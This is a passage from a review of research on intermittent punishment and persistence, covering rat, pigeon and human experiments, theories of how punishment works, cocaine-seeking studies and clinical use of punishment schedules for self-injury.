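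Nevin preferred the proportional one. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* explains that his theory, behavioral momentum, compares the rate of responding to a moving object's velocity and the rate of reward to its mass. A heavier object is harder to stop, so a richer supply of reward should make a response harder to extinguish. The mass includes any reward in the same situation, even reward that the response did not earn. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* points out that free rewards should therefore both lower the rate of a response and make it more persistent, and that clinicians have seen this when they reward an alternative behavior.

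Seitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Nevin in which pecking one key always brought pigeons food, while pecking another brought it every 30 seconds on average. Training and extinction alternated daily. On days 2 to 5, partly rewarded pecking was slightly more persistent, measured as a proportion of all pecks in extinction. After 75 to 125 days, the results instead agreed with momentum theory. One explanation is that, after going through extinction many times, the birds could recognize its start equally easily on both keys. If so, the partial reinforcement extinction effect occurs mainly when animals first encounter extinction.

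According to *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), Nevin's theory allows partial reward to either slow or speed up extinction. A lower rate of reward weakens a response, but the similarity between partial reward and extinction makes the loss of reward less disruptive. In an experiment with people reported in the paper, partial reward made them more likely to keep choosing an option after the rewards stopped. This gain was much smaller than the loss during training, when people chose the option less often because it rewarded them less reliably. Outside the laboratory, tree planters were less productive when their pay was uncertain, even in cases where it was higher on average.

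### When the animal has met shock before

*Resistance to Punishment and Extinction Following Training With Shock or Nonreinforcement* (Brown and Wagner, 1964) connected this research to punishment. Brown and Wagner trained three groups of 30 rats to run down a runway for food. One group found food on half of its runs. Another found food on every run but also received shocks that grew gradually stronger during training. The third always found food and received no shock. They then either stopped the food or introduced strong punishment. Both the partly rewarded rats and the rats trained with shock persisted more than the third group, whether they faced the loss of food or the punishment.

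Training with either shock or missing food also made rats more resistant to the other. Partly rewarded rats had never been shocked in the runway, and shocked rats had always found food there, yet each group resisted the unfamiliar condition better than rats that had always found food without shock. Amsel's theory can explain this if fear and frustration feel similar enough that learning to run despite one helps rats run despite the other. Capaldi's theory would require the memory of a shock to be similar to the memory of an empty goal box. Gallistel and Gibbon's theory has more difficulty, because a rat that has always found food should notice quickly when the food stops, even if it was also shocked on the way.

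The shock in this experiment increased gradually, which makes it different from occasional shock. Solomon had noted that animals adapt to a shock that starts weak and grows slowly. But the persistence doesn't depend entirely on a gradual start. Banks (1966) and Halevy, Feldon and Weiner (1987) gave rats intermittent shock before shocking them on every trial, and these rats persisted more under the continuous shock than rats without that experience.

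#### How often and how strong

Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, varied the number and strength of shocks, without any gradual increase. He trained 84 rats to run down an alley for a pellet, six times a day. For the next ten days, nine groups of eight rats had two, three or four of their six daily runs end with no pellet for some groups and a shock for others. The shock was 150 or 175 volts, lasted a tenth of a second, and came just after the rat picked up the pellet. A control group of 12 rats always found food and received no shock. All the rats then had ten days without food or shock.

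All nine groups kept running longer than the control group. The table ranks the ten groups by persistence, from 1 (most persistent) to 10 (the control group).

| Event during training | On 2 of 6 runs | On 3 of 6 runs | On 4 of 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no food | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 150-volt shock | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 175-volt shock | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The differences between the groups ranked 7, 8 and 9 were not reliable. More missed meals made the rats more persistent. With the weaker shock, persistence was highest when half the runs brought shock, and with the stronger shock it was highest when only a third did. Young and Speier (1979), in *Punishment and resistance to extinction*, also found signs that persistence does not simply rise or fall as the shock gets stronger. Their 48 rats pressed a lever for sugar and received a shock for every second press on average.

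Linden explained his results by proposing that rats persist most when the fear they learned to run through was about as unpleasant as the frustration of extinction. Too little or too much shock would make the fear milder or worse than the frustration, and so prepare them less well for it. This is plausible, but Linden had no separate measure of how unpleasant the rats found either experience, and he thought running speed was a poor measure of fear. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had used a separate measure of unpleasantness to predict in advance how much shock produces the most persistence.

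His results are harder to reconcile with two other accounts. Capaldi's theory implies that rats should persist longer if they have had more switches from an unpleasant run to a good one, or longer strings of unpleasant runs. This was true for missed meals, but the rats with the most shocks were not the most persistent. Another account, learned helplessness, holds that animals exposed to shock may lose the ability to avoid unpleasant events and so keep experiencing frustration. If so, the rats with the strongest and most frequent shocks should have been the most persistent, but they ranked ninth.

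Because Linden chose the unpleasant runs largely at random, his experiment didn't separate the order of the trials from their number. Dyck, Mellgren and Nation (1974), in *Punishment of appetitively reinforced instrumental behavior*, kept the number constant. Two groups of 20 rats had equal amounts of punishment and of missed food in a runway, but rewarded runs followed punished runs in one group and unrewarded runs in the other. Half of each group then went through extinction with shock and half without. On Capaldi's theory, the rats that had gone from punishment to food should do relatively better when extinction included shock, and the other group should do relatively better when it didn't.

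#### Failures of transfer

Occasional shock doesn't always make animals more persistent. In an earlier experiment, Linden found that rats punished with 125 volts on half their runs were no more persistent in extinction than rats that weren't shocked. These shocks hadn't slowed the rats in training either. Shocks of 150 volts did increase persistence, and by more than shocks of 175 volts did.

Amsel's theory fits this failure fairly well. A shock too weak to disturb the rat gives it no chance to learn to run while disturbed. Counterconditioning also seems to take time. Green and colleagues describe rats that drank much less when they were switched from strong sugar water to a weaker solution. Rats that had enough sessions with the weak solution to recover fully were later undisturbed by a cut in food in a runway, but rats that had only one session didn't show this benefit. By the same logic,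 an animal punished so hard that it gives up during training wouldn't learn persistence, because it would never find the reward that follows the shock.

### Getting used to the shock

A simpler explanation for resistance to punishment is that the animal gets used to the shock, so it hurts or frightens the animal less. Many findings are consistent with this. Nearly all of Linden's punished groups ran more slowly at first but were back to normal speed by the fourth day of punishment. Chen and Amsel mention several unpublished experiments in which rats shocked outside the runway, without food afterward, seemed more persistent in extinction than rats that were not shocked. These rats could not have learned that food follows shock, so exposure to shock alone may increase persistence.

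But adaptation to shock can't explain why Brown and Wagner's partly rewarded rats resisted shock, since they hadn't felt any in training. It also doesn't easily explain why rats trained with shock resisted the loss of food, unless getting used to shock makes an animal less easily upset in general. Nor does it explain why shocks of 125 volts had no effect. A 1960 experiment by Neal Miller supports the view that the circumstances matter. Rats that had received gradually increasing shocks along with food in a runway later resisted a strong shock there better than rats that had received the earlier shocks somewhere else.

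The two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply to the gradual shocks in Brown and Wagner's experiment. If animals only get used to a particular shock, a new punisher should work as well as it would have before. If they learn to keep going through unpleasant events to get a reward, both a new punisher and withdrawing the reward should suppress the response less.

Habit may also play a part. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press a lever for the chance to take cocaine or food. The chance came either after about 20 presses or at the first press after about a minute. The researchers then punished the rats with shock for four days. The training schedule influenced how well the rats working for cocaine resisted the shock, even though both schedules left most presses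 unrewarded. The researchers expected this because interval schedules, such as the second one, tend to produce habits, which animals perform with little regard for consequences. If this explanation is right, the pattern of reward during training can affect resistance to punishment without the animal learning to tolerate anything.

### Children and a loud buzzer

A 1970 study by Jan Deur and Ross Parke is the best-known test of these ideas in children. Some boys earned a reward every time they hit a large padded doll. Others earned one for half of their hits, and the other half brought nothing for one group and a loud buzzer for another. Deur and Parke then either ended the rewards or sounded the buzzer after every hit, and let the boys stop when they liked.

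The boys who had heard the occasional buzzer hit the doll most persistently, both when the rewards stopped and when every hit brought the buzzer. Those who had always earned a reward gave up soonest. The buzzer still had some effect, since punishing every hit reduced hitting more than simply stopping the rewards did. The boys whose unrewarded hits brought nothing had earned rewards as often as those whose unrewarded hits brought the buzzer, but they were less persistent. This suggests that occasional punishment adds to the persistence that occasional reward produces.

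This is one reason clinicians often advise starting with continuous punishment. However, the study can't show whether the boys had learned to persist through something unpleasant or had merely grown used to the noise, because the punisher was the same in training and in the test. The situation was also unusual because an adult had invited the boys to hit the doll and rewarded them for it. A boy might reasonably have taken an occasional buzzer as part of the game, unlike a scolding at home for hitting a brother or sister.

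## Which learning process explains the weakness of occasional punishment?

Learning to persist can explain why occasional punishment loses its effect over time, but not why it is often weak from the start. That depends on how punishment reduces behavior. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists debated whether punishment frightens the animal, teaches it to do something else, or weakens the response. More recent experiments suggest that many animals and people may never work out which of their acts brings the punishment.

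### Fear, avoidance and direct weakening

In 1963 Church listed six possible mechanisms. Four could work even if the response did not produce the shock. The shock might frighten the animal, make it jump in a way that interferes with the response, strengthen whatever the animal was doing when the shock ended, or act as a signal. Edwin Guthrie, a learning theorist, illustrated interference with a dog learning to jump through a hoop, where the effect of punishment depends on whether it lands on the dog's front or rear. The other two mechanisms, avoidance and direct weakening, require the response to produce the shock. No major theorist relied on only one mechanism. Dinsmoor favored avoidance but needed four of the others to explain the known results.

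On the fear account, shock makes an animal afraid of the lever, and the fear disrupts its pressing. If one press in 50 brings shock, the fear has many chances to fade during the 49 safe presses, which would make occasional punishment weak.

The fear account does not make clear how fear stops a response. Estes pointed out in 1967 that saying a frightened rat freezes only describes what the rat does. He had originally assumed that fear brings unfamiliar bodily sensations, and that any unfamiliar change disrupts a habit. But a strange noise disrupts a rat most the first time and less each time after, whereas the effect of punishment usually grows with repetition.

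In the avoidance account, which Mowrer and Dinsmoor developed, the early parts of the punished act become frightening. A rat feels fear as it reaches for the lever, and the fear subsides if it turns away. This relief rewards turning away, just as food rewards pressing. When shocks are rare, reaching for the lever arouses little fear, so turning away brings little relief and the rat keeps pressing for food.

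Estes thought avoidance was the weak part of the usual theories. A strong enough shock quickly suppresses pressing in nearly every rat, but experimenters often find it extremely hard to teach rats to avoid similar shocks by doing something else. If suppression depended on learning to avoid, it should be just as slow and unreliable. Schuster and Rachlin objected in 1968 that it is hard to say what result could disprove the theory, because the fear and the relief both occur inside the animal.

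In the simplest account, which Thorndike proposed in 1913 and later abandoned, a punisher weakens a response just as a reward strengthens it. Occasional punishment would then be weak because it removes only a little of the response's strength, while unpunished responses keep earning food. The main problem for this account is that responding recovers after punishment stops, as Estes saw in his rats.

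### Do other acts crowd out the punished one?

Apart from the theory that punishment weakens the act itself, most theories of the time held that a punished act declines because another act takes its place. According to Dunham's *Punishment: Method and Theory* (1971), nobody had tested this directly. Experimenters recorded only the punished response and, when it fell, inferred that something else had replaced it.

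Dunham's laboratory therefore recorded several activities at once in nine gerbils. Each gerbil spent 30 minutes a day in a chamber with food, water and paper to shred, and eating, drinking and shredding filled about 25 of those minutes. The experimenters then punished three gerbils for eating, three for drinking and three for shredding. They gave a shock of 0.2 milliamperes as soon as the punished activity began and again every two seconds until it stopped. The shocks also made the gerbils bite the metal floor, so the experimenters recorded that too.

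The gerbils quickly did less of whichever act was punished, and each did only one other act more than before. Paper shredding increased in all three gerbils punished for eating, and floor biting increased in all three punished for shredding. Of the three punished for drinking, two shredded more paper and one bit the floor more.

The timing is the strongest evidence against the replacement theory. The other acts were disrupted at first and rose only slowly, after the punished act had already fallen, so their rise could not have caused the fall. In several gerbils, floor biting also faded as training went on, although it should have become more common if reactions to shock were replacing the punished act. The theory could still be right if an unrecorded act, such as crouching, replaced the punished act in the early sessions. With three animals in each group, the experiment can't rule this out.

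Dunham suggested replacing the older theories with two rules. The act that shock follows most often or soonest will decline, and the act that most reliably brings a period without shock will increase. Because the rules compare acts with each other, even rare shocks should make the punished act the one that declines. But if only one press in 50 brings shock, pressing is almost as safe as grooming or exploring, and the rules don't predict how much it will decline.

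### Shock as a brake on hunger

Estes's 1967 theory held that punishment suppresses a response by reducing motivation, rather than through competing acts or direct weakening. In this theory, an animal responds only when a cue it has connected with the response coincides with support from a drive such as hunger. Expecting a shock activates a separate system for pain and danger, which inhibits the support from hunger. The animal still knows that the lever brings food, but it presses the lever less often.

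Suppose a hungry rat notices the lever once a second, and its hunger leads it to press half of those times, or about every two seconds. If the expectation of shock reduces this to one time in ten, the rat will press about every ten seconds. Its pressing has fallen by 80 percent, although the connection between lever and food is unchanged. When the expectation fades, pressing returns. Occasional shocks should produce a weaker expectation and therefore a smaller reduction, and a hungrier animal should slow less, as Azrin's pigeons did.

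The theory also predicts that expecting shock should have opposite effects on different behaviors, slowing a rat that is working for food but not one that is working to avoid shock, because the danger system supports avoidance. Experiments had already found that a signal before shock usually slows animals working for food and speeds up animals working to avoid shock. Neither freezing nor a general disruption of habits easily explains the speeding up.

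The theory explains Dunham's results with gerbils less well. Gerbils punished for eating kept drinking their usual amount, although a general suppression of drives such as hunger and thirst should have reduced both eating and drinking. Estes could reply that particular cues trigger the expectation of shock, so the sight of food might trigger it while the sight of water does not. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to distinguish from direct weakening, except in how it explains recovery.

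### Does punishment subtract from reward?

Choices between two sources of reward offer a more exact test. An animal with two levers or keys that pay off at different rates tends to divide its responses in roughly the same proportion as the rewards. If one key brings 80 rewards an hour and the other 40, it will respond about twice as often on the first. Two models extend this rule to punishment. In both, B is the rate of responding on each side, R is the rate of reward and P is the rate of punishment:

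subtraction: B1/B2 = (R1 − P1) ÷ (R2 − P2)

competition: B1/B2 = (R1 + P2) ÷ (R2 + P1)

Under subtraction, punishment weakens a response directly, because each punishment cancels part of the reward for that response. Competition is closer to avoidance, because each punishment for one response works like an extra reward for the other.

Punishing only one response doesn't separate the models well, since both predict a shift to the other response. Deluty, who proposed the competition model in 1976, found that rats moved away from the lever that brought more shock, but subtraction would predict that too. A better test is to punish two unequal options equally. Suppose that the two keys bring 80 and 40 rewards an hour, and the experimenter adds 30 punishments an hour to each:

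| | Subtraction | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 to 1 | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 to 1 |
| 30 punishments an hour on each key | 50 ÷ 10 = 5 to 1 | 110 ÷ 70 = 1.57 to 1 |

Under subtraction, the punishment should strengthen the preference for the richer key, and under competition it should weaken it. Farley and de Villiers each published a test of this kind with pigeons in 1980, and in both tests the preference for the richer key became stronger.

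In 2003 Critchfield and three colleagues found a similar result in college students, who clicked a mouse to earn money and sometimes lost money. Subtraction fit 12 of 14 comparisons better than competition. But when Klapes and two colleagues re-examined the students' data in 2018, subtraction did not convincingly outperform an equation that ignored punishment. The evidence favors subtraction over competition but doesn't show that subtraction accurately describes human choice.

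Subtraction also shows why occasional punishment can look weak when rewards are plentiful. Suppose the richer key brings three punishments an hour, the other brings none, and each punishment cancels one reward. With 80 and 40 rewards an hour, the preference for the richer key drops only from 2:1 to 1.93:1 (77 ÷ 40). With eight and four rewards an hour, it drops to 1.25:1 (5 ÷ 4). This is consistent with Church and Raymond's finding that shock slowed rats more when food came less often.

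The model can account for both that finding and Holz's result, in which shock reduced responding by the same proportion on a rich key and a poor one that had similar numbers of shocks per meal. Suppose the keys bring 80 and 20 meals an hour, with 20 and 5 shocks. Under subtraction, the preference stays at 60 ÷ 15, or 4 to 1. Under competition, it would fall to 85 ÷ 40, or about 2.1 to 1.

Both models are crude because they treat one punishment as equal to one reward. A strong shock might outweigh ten pellets, so even rare shocks could suppress a response. If the punishments for a response outweigh its rewards, subtraction gives a negative number, which can only mean that the animal stops responding. Both models also assume that the animal knows which response caused each punishment, which may often be untrue.

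### Learning which act is to blame

The rats in Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, seem to have feared shock without knowing that it depended on their own responses, which is the contingency in the title. Forty-eight rats learned to press two levers, available at the same time, that each delivered food on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. For the next six days, pressing one lever also produced a ten-second warning cue about once a minute that ended in a half-second shock. The cue was a tone for some rats and a flashing light for others. Pressing the other lever produced a harmless cue at the same rate.

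On average, the rats learned to avoid the punished lever, but individual rats differed widely. The researchers sorted them into two groups by how they had behaved over the six days. One group of 15 pressed the punished lever much less and kept pressing the safe one. The other 33 rats pressed both levers only modestly less than before.

The two groups slowed about equally during the warning cue, so the 33 insensitive rats were not indifferent to shock. The groups had also pressed for food at about the same rate before punishment, which makes a stronger appetite for food an unlikely explanation. The experimenters raised the shock from 0.3 milliamperes to as much as 0.6 for rats that did not slow down. The insensitive rats received larger increases than the others, but most still did not learn to avoid the lever.

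Shocks that come regardless of behavior also modestly reduce pressing on both levers. The researchers concluded that the insensitive rats had most likely failed to learn that pressing one particular lever caused the shock. They acknowledged that the rats might have known this but been unable to hold back. If so, the problem was specific to the punished lever, because the same rats held back during the warning cue.

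The evidence that rats differ is stronger than the evidence that they fall into two types. The statistical method sorts animals into as many groups as the researcher requests, and two, three or four groups fit the data about equally well. With three groups, the method separated out four females that at first nearly stopped pressing both levers. By the later sessions they avoided only the punished lever, as if they had been generally afraid at first and then learned which lever led to punishment.

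The warning cue may have made the task harder. An earlier review by several of the same researchers, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, noted that a tone between a response and a shock can slow learning about the response, because the tone predicts the shock better than the response does. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins that a signal removed the effect of delay. The results may differ because their signal followed every choice of the punished bar, whereas the cue in the 2019 experiment followed only a few presses. The rats in that experiment learned that the cue always led to shock, but most did not learn that pressing sometimes led to the cue.

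#### The same pattern in people

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) turned the rat experiment into a computer game for 135 people. Participants clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50 percent chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, one in five clicks on one of the planets also brought a spaceship, which attacked and took 20 percent of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet brought a harmless ship just as often. Half of the times a ship appeared, players could buy a shield for 50 points.

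Forty-three players moved their clicks to the safe planet and 92 did not. The 92 clicked about as much as the others but made no reliable gain in points once the attacks began. They disliked the attacks just as much and knew which ship would attack. They rated the rewards slightly lower than the other players did, so valuing the rewards more does not explain their behavior. But they did not know that clicking on one planet was bringing the attacking ship.

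If ignorance is the problem, telling people the rule should solve it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, tested this in three experiments with the same game, this time without the shield. After three blocks of three minutes with attacks, the researchers told the players exactly which planet brought them. Each player had to pass a short test on the rule before playing one more block. The players fell into three groups:

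| What varied | Avoided the planet before being told | Avoided it only after being told | Kept clicking after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the ship (0, 1.5 or 3 seconds) | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| Chance of the ship per click (10, 20 or 40 percent) | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| Rare large losses or frequent small ones | 33 | 39 | 22 |

In the first experiment, the length of the delay made no reliable difference. In the second, players avoided the punished planet most when 40 percent of clicks on it brought the attacking ship. Players were more likely to keep clicking on that planet after being told the rule if the ship had been rare. But more frequent attacks also caused greater losses, so the second experiment could not separate the effect of those losses from the effect of the rule being easier to notice.

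In the third experiment, every player faced the same expected loss of 4 percent of their points per click on the punished planet. Each click had a 40 percent chance of leading to a loss of 10 percent for some players, and a 10 percent chance of leading to a loss of 40 percent for the others. Players avoided the planet more when the losses were small and frequent. This suggests that rare punishment deters less than frequent punishment, even when it is severe enough to make the expected loss equal.

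The fear and direct-weakening accounts don't easily explain why some players changed as soon as they were told which planet caused the attacks, when nine minutes of experiencing the attacks had done little to change their behavior. But between a fifth and a third of the players in each experiment kept clicking on the punished planet after passing the test. Some still blamed the safe planet for the attacks when the researchers asked again. Most players acted on their beliefs about which planet was to blame, but this group did not. Ignorance therefore explains most, but not all, of the insensitivity in these experiments.

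The researchers also found that the chance of the ship appearing no longer affected avoidance once they accounted for the three groups. This adds little, because they had formed the groups from the same avoidance scores. The comparison between players who faced frequent and rare losses is more convincing, because the researchers assigned players to those conditions at random.

#### Why rare punishment is hard to trace

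Occasional punishment can give an animal too little evidence to identify its cause. Suppose a rat presses each of two levers 20 times, and one lever delivers a shock on one press in 20 on average. The rat has a 36 percent chance of receiving no shock at all. If the lever delivered a shock on half of presses on average, that chance would be less than one in a million. Even after a single shock, the rat has little basis for judging whether the lever, the chamber or something else caused it, and the many safe presses suggest that the lever is harmless.

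The 2019 experiment used an interval schedule for the cue, so slowing down gave a rat little evidence that the shocks depended on its pressing. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suspected that this sparse schedule had increased the number of insensitive rats.

This explanation fits some older results. Lande's pigeons, which kept pecking slowly after the shocks became rare, may have learned the connection between pecking and shock earlier, while the shocks were frequent. The explanation also fits Cohen's finding that delayed shock suppressed rats' behavior only when it was strong enough to frighten them anyway.

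This explanation fits other results less well. Azrin's pigeons had only one key, and each shock came at the moment of a peck, which should have made the cause fairly obvious, but they still pecked through occasional shocks. They may have understood the connection and found the food worth the shocks. Rats have also kept seeking drugs when response and shock were much more closely connected than in the 2019 experiment.

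An early failure to learn may be hard to correct. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026), researchers altered activity in a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons while rats were first learning about a punished lever. Later, without the treatment, these rats still pressed the punished lever more than untreated rats, but pressed the safe lever no more than they did. When the rats could choose between the levers, the two groups did not reliably differ. The experiment was small, so the apparent difference between the tests may not mean much.

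### Cocaine, sugar and another choice

An animal that knows what caused a punishment still has to decide whether the reward is worth the punishment and what it could do instead. Addiction researchers have studied this decision closely because people with addictions often keep using a drug despite its harm. In many of their experiments, they punish a rat only some of the times it seeks the drug.

Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, separated seeking cocaine from taking it. Rats pressed a seeking lever until a random interval averaging two minutes had passed. A taking lever then appeared, and one press on it delivered cocaine into a vein. During eight days of punishment, a random half of these cycles ended in a 0.5-milliampere shock instead of cocaine. The shock followed the press that completed the seeking stage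 in some rats and the press on the taking lever in others.

All the groups reduced their responding, and rats working for sugar water reduced it much more than rats working for cocaine. When cocaine was the only reward available, punishing seeking worked better than punishing taking. This agrees with Moffitt's view that punishment works best early in a chain of acts. No group lost the drug without also receiving shock, so losing the drug on half of the cycles may have caused part of the suppression.

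Some rats could also get sugar water by poking their noses into a dispenser while they were seeking or taking cocaine. With this alternative, punishing cocaine taking worked as well as punishing cocaine seeking. The rats also got more sugar water once the shocks began, and those punished for taking cocaine switched from responding almost entirely for cocaine to responding mostly for sugar.

The second experiment tested whether a longer history with the drug changes this. For about two weeks before punishment, 105 rats had access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day, and the six-hour rats increased their intake during that time. Without sugar water, punishment suppressed cocaine seeking less in the six-hour rats than in the one-hour rats. With sugar water, the two groups slowed by similar amounts on average.

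But even with sugar water, a minority of rats still pressed the seeking lever more than 100 times a session after several days of punishment. These persistent rats were more common after six-hour access, although the difference was barely significant. Sugar water reduced seeking mainly in rats that were already fairly sensitive to punishment, and it did not reduce the number of persistent rats. Pelloux and colleagues suggested that once seeking has become a habit, an alternative reward makes most rats weigh its consequences again, and that the persistent rats are unable to make this change. They did not measure habit directly, so this remains a guess.

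All of these rats were male, and the sexes may differ. In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025), when choosing cocaine brought punishment, male rats switched mostly to sugar water, while females more often made no choice. An alternative reward may therefore make punishment more effective in males partly by drawing them away from cocaine, while in females punishment may mainly reduce responding.

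The size of the drug reward also matters. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, a 2012 review, describes several experiments in which animals chose between two options, one of which came with either a shock or an unpleasant injection of histamine. The animals shifted toward the unpunished option in every experiment, but in one, a larger dose of cocaine with the shock offset some of this shift. Subtraction predicts this trade-off if the model counts the strength of the reward and the punisher as well as their frequency.

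#### When the reward schedule makes rats resistant

Jones and colleagues found that how an animal earns a reward also influences how well punishment works. Their 120 rats seeking cocaine and 55 seeking food used a similar two-lever arrangement, with the seeking lever on either a ratio or an interval schedule. During punishment, the rats received a 0.4-milliampere shock at the end of the seeking stage on a random third of the trials. The reward was still available after the shock, unlike in the experiment by Pelloux and colleagues.

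Rats seeking cocaine on the interval schedule kept completing a larger share of their usual trials than rats on the ratio schedule, most of which cut back sharply. The interval rats therefore took more shocks relative to their earlier rate of drug use. Females seeking food showed the same difference between schedules, while most males seeking food resisted punishment on both. Males may have wanted the food more. They gained about 100 grams during the experiment while females gained about 20, and the males that had earned food fastest before punishment also resisted punishment most. Reward rate did not predict resistance in the same way in rats seeking cocaine.

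Part of the difference between schedules comes from how they deliver rewards. A rat on an interval schedule can press much more slowly and still get nearly all of its rewards and shocks. The rats seeking cocaine, for example, reduced their pressing by similar proportions on both schedules, but the interval rats completed more of their usual trials.

Jones and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation. If it were, the fastest pressers on the interval schedule should have resisted punishment most, because they had the most room to slow down without losing rewards. But how fast a rat had pressed before punishment did not predict how well it resisted. The researchers preferred to explain the resistance by habit, which interval schedules tend to produce. The rats may also have failed to notice what caused the shock. The experiment had no second, unpunished lever to test whether they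 knew which response to avoid.

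## Do the findings hold for children, patients and other people?

Results from rats and pigeons may carry over poorly to people, because researchers have given nearly all the strong shocks in punishment research to animals. People in experiments and treatments mostly face milder consequences, such as losing a dollar or sitting out of a game for a few minutes, and researchers can tell them the rule. In *On the status of knowledge for using punishment*, Lerman and Vorndran (2002) reviewed the laboratory findings alongside studies that used punishment to treat behavior disorders. They concluded that clinicians needed a much better understanding of punishment, partly so that they could make mild procedures more effective and later withdraw them without losing the benefit.

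Most of the clinical studies are of children and adults with developmental disabilities who injure themselves or disrupt a classroom, and few have more than five participants. Researchers usually record each person's behavior before treatment, during it, and again after changing the schedule. If self-injury falls whenever staff punish every instance and rises whenever they punish only some, the schedule is very likely the cause in that person. It is much harder to tell how many other people would react the same way.

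### Thinning the schedule

Parents, teachers and staff in residential homes cannot watch one person all day, so they probably can't keep up a treatment that requires punishing every instance of a behavior. Clinicians therefore want to know whether they can start by punishing every instance and then gradually punish less often, which they call thinning the schedule.

Lerman, Iwata and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of intermittent punishment on self-injurious behavior*, tested intermittent punishment with five people who had profound intellectual disabilities and injured themselves. They first ran a functional analysis, a set of test conditions that helps identify what rewards a behavior. In all five people, the reward did not come from others, through attention for example, so staff could not withhold it. Staff then punished every instance of self-injury, using time-out with one person and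 physical restraint with the other four, and self-injury fell substantially.

The researchers then punished self-injury intermittently, on a fixed-interval schedule of either two or five minutes. Self-injury returned to roughly its original level in four of the five people. For these four, the researchers went back to continuous punishment and then gradually lengthened the interval. Self-injury stayed low in two of them through the final schedule, which, according to Lerman and Vorndran, allowed one punishment every five minutes. In the other two, intermittent punishment failed despite repeated attempts.

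So two people responded to a schedule that had failed with them earlier. This may be because, on an interval schedule, a larger share of responses is punished when the behavior is rare. Suppose a man hits himself ten times a minute. On a five-minute schedule, only about one blow in 50 leads to restraint. But if treatment has already reduced his self-injury to one blow every ten minutes, the interval has always run out by the time he hits himself again, so every blow leads to restraint. Gradual thinning keeps the behavior rare while the interval grows.

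If this is right, the success is fragile. A few bad days could raise the rate of blows, staff would then punish a smaller share of them, and the rate could rise further. Thinning on an interval schedule would also show little about whether punishment still works when few blows are punished. The explanation does not account for the two failures, and the four people's longer experience with continuous punishment may also have mattered, as it perhaps did for Lande's pigeons.

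A ratio schedule gives no such help, because the share of responses punished stays the same however rare the behavior becomes. *A procedure for thinning the schedule of time-out* (2012) used variable-ratio schedules with three young students whose problem behavior occurred during enjoyable activities. Time-out reduced the behavior even when it followed only some instances, as long as that share was fairly large. The researchers sometimes added warnings to help thin the schedule, but they tested these too little to show whether they helped.

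Two older studies had one participant each. In 1973 Clark and three colleagues compared several schedules of time-out for a child's disruptive behavior. The child disrupted less when a larger share of disruptive acts led to time-out, but the relationship was not linear, and some intermittent schedules worked nearly as well as punishing every act. Cipani and colleagues (1991), in *Continuous vs. Intermittent punishment*, found that the effect of intermittent punishment can depend on the punisher. Punishing one response in four on average worked as well as punishing every response with one punisher but not with another. This agrees with Storms and Boroczi's finding that longer shocks made up for punishing fewer of rats' presses, but a single case can't establish which punishers generally still work when used less often.

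Staff can also save effort by punishing a behavior only when it becomes frequent. In one study, the only participant was a 28-year-old man with autism who severely injured himself at an adult day program with limited staff. Staff delivered a punisher only when his self-injury reached a set rate, and the self-injury fell substantially and stayed lower over the long term. For someone who injures himself in bursts, this rule has an advantage over punishing at random, because a single blow goes unpunished but continuing makes punishment increasingly likely.

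Clinicians have added little to this evidence since 2002, particularly on strong punishers. The CESS Task Force (2022), which reviewed contingent electric skin shock, found almost no peer-reviewed studies of its use for severe behavior disorders in behavior-analytic journals over the previous 20 years. The exceptions were six retrospective analyses of records from one institution, the Judge Rotenberg Center, and a 2004 case study of a three-year-old whose helmet gave a shock when the child made certain head movements. There are ethical reasons for the shortage. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* reports that some autism rights and neurodiversity activists regard punishment-based treatment as inhumane and harmful. The evidence for Solomon's claim that strong punishers have lasting effects therefore still comes mostly from animals.

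### When the reward stops at the same time

Occasional punishment may have contributed little in some cases where it seemed to work, because the reward stopped at the same time. For example, a father might stop buying sweets for a boy who screams in shops, and also send him to his room after about one outburst in ten. If the boy improves, the father may credit the punishment, although ending the reward (extinction) could have produced the improvement on its own.

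Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher (1969), in *Reward-punishment relationships*, showed in rats how much this matters. They trained 64 hungry rats to press a bar for food and then assigned four rats to each of 16 combinations of food and shock. Food followed every press, every second press, every fourth press or no press. Shock, at 0.4 milliamperes for one second, followed every press, every fourth press, every 16th press or no press. The experiment continued until a rat had gone 1,000 seconds without pressing. The table shows the average number of presses by that point:

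| | Food for every press | Food for every 2nd press | Food for every 4th press | No food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shock for every press** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Shock for every 4th press** | 14 | 15 | 11 | 22 |
| **Shock for every 16th press** | 102 | 168 | 177 | 48 |
| **No shock** | 234 | 397 | 920 | 234 |

While food continued, the rats shocked for every 16th press kept going for 102 to 177 presses and took six to 11 shocks on average. Without food, rats on the same shock schedule stopped after 48 presses and about three shocks. Across all the shock schedules, rats without food gave up after about three to five shocks, however many presses separated the shocks. An experimenter who saw only the results without food would conclude that shocking one press in 16 works very well.

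The unpunished rats with food eventually stopped because they were full, which makes the bottom row harder to interpret. Every shock on the leanest schedule came with a pellet, which could have made the shock less unpleasant or even a sign of food. Each average comes from only four rats tested on one day. Still, the last column differs greatly from the others. Beecroft and colleagues suggested that intermittent punishment may be weaker than continuous punishment only when some reward is still available.

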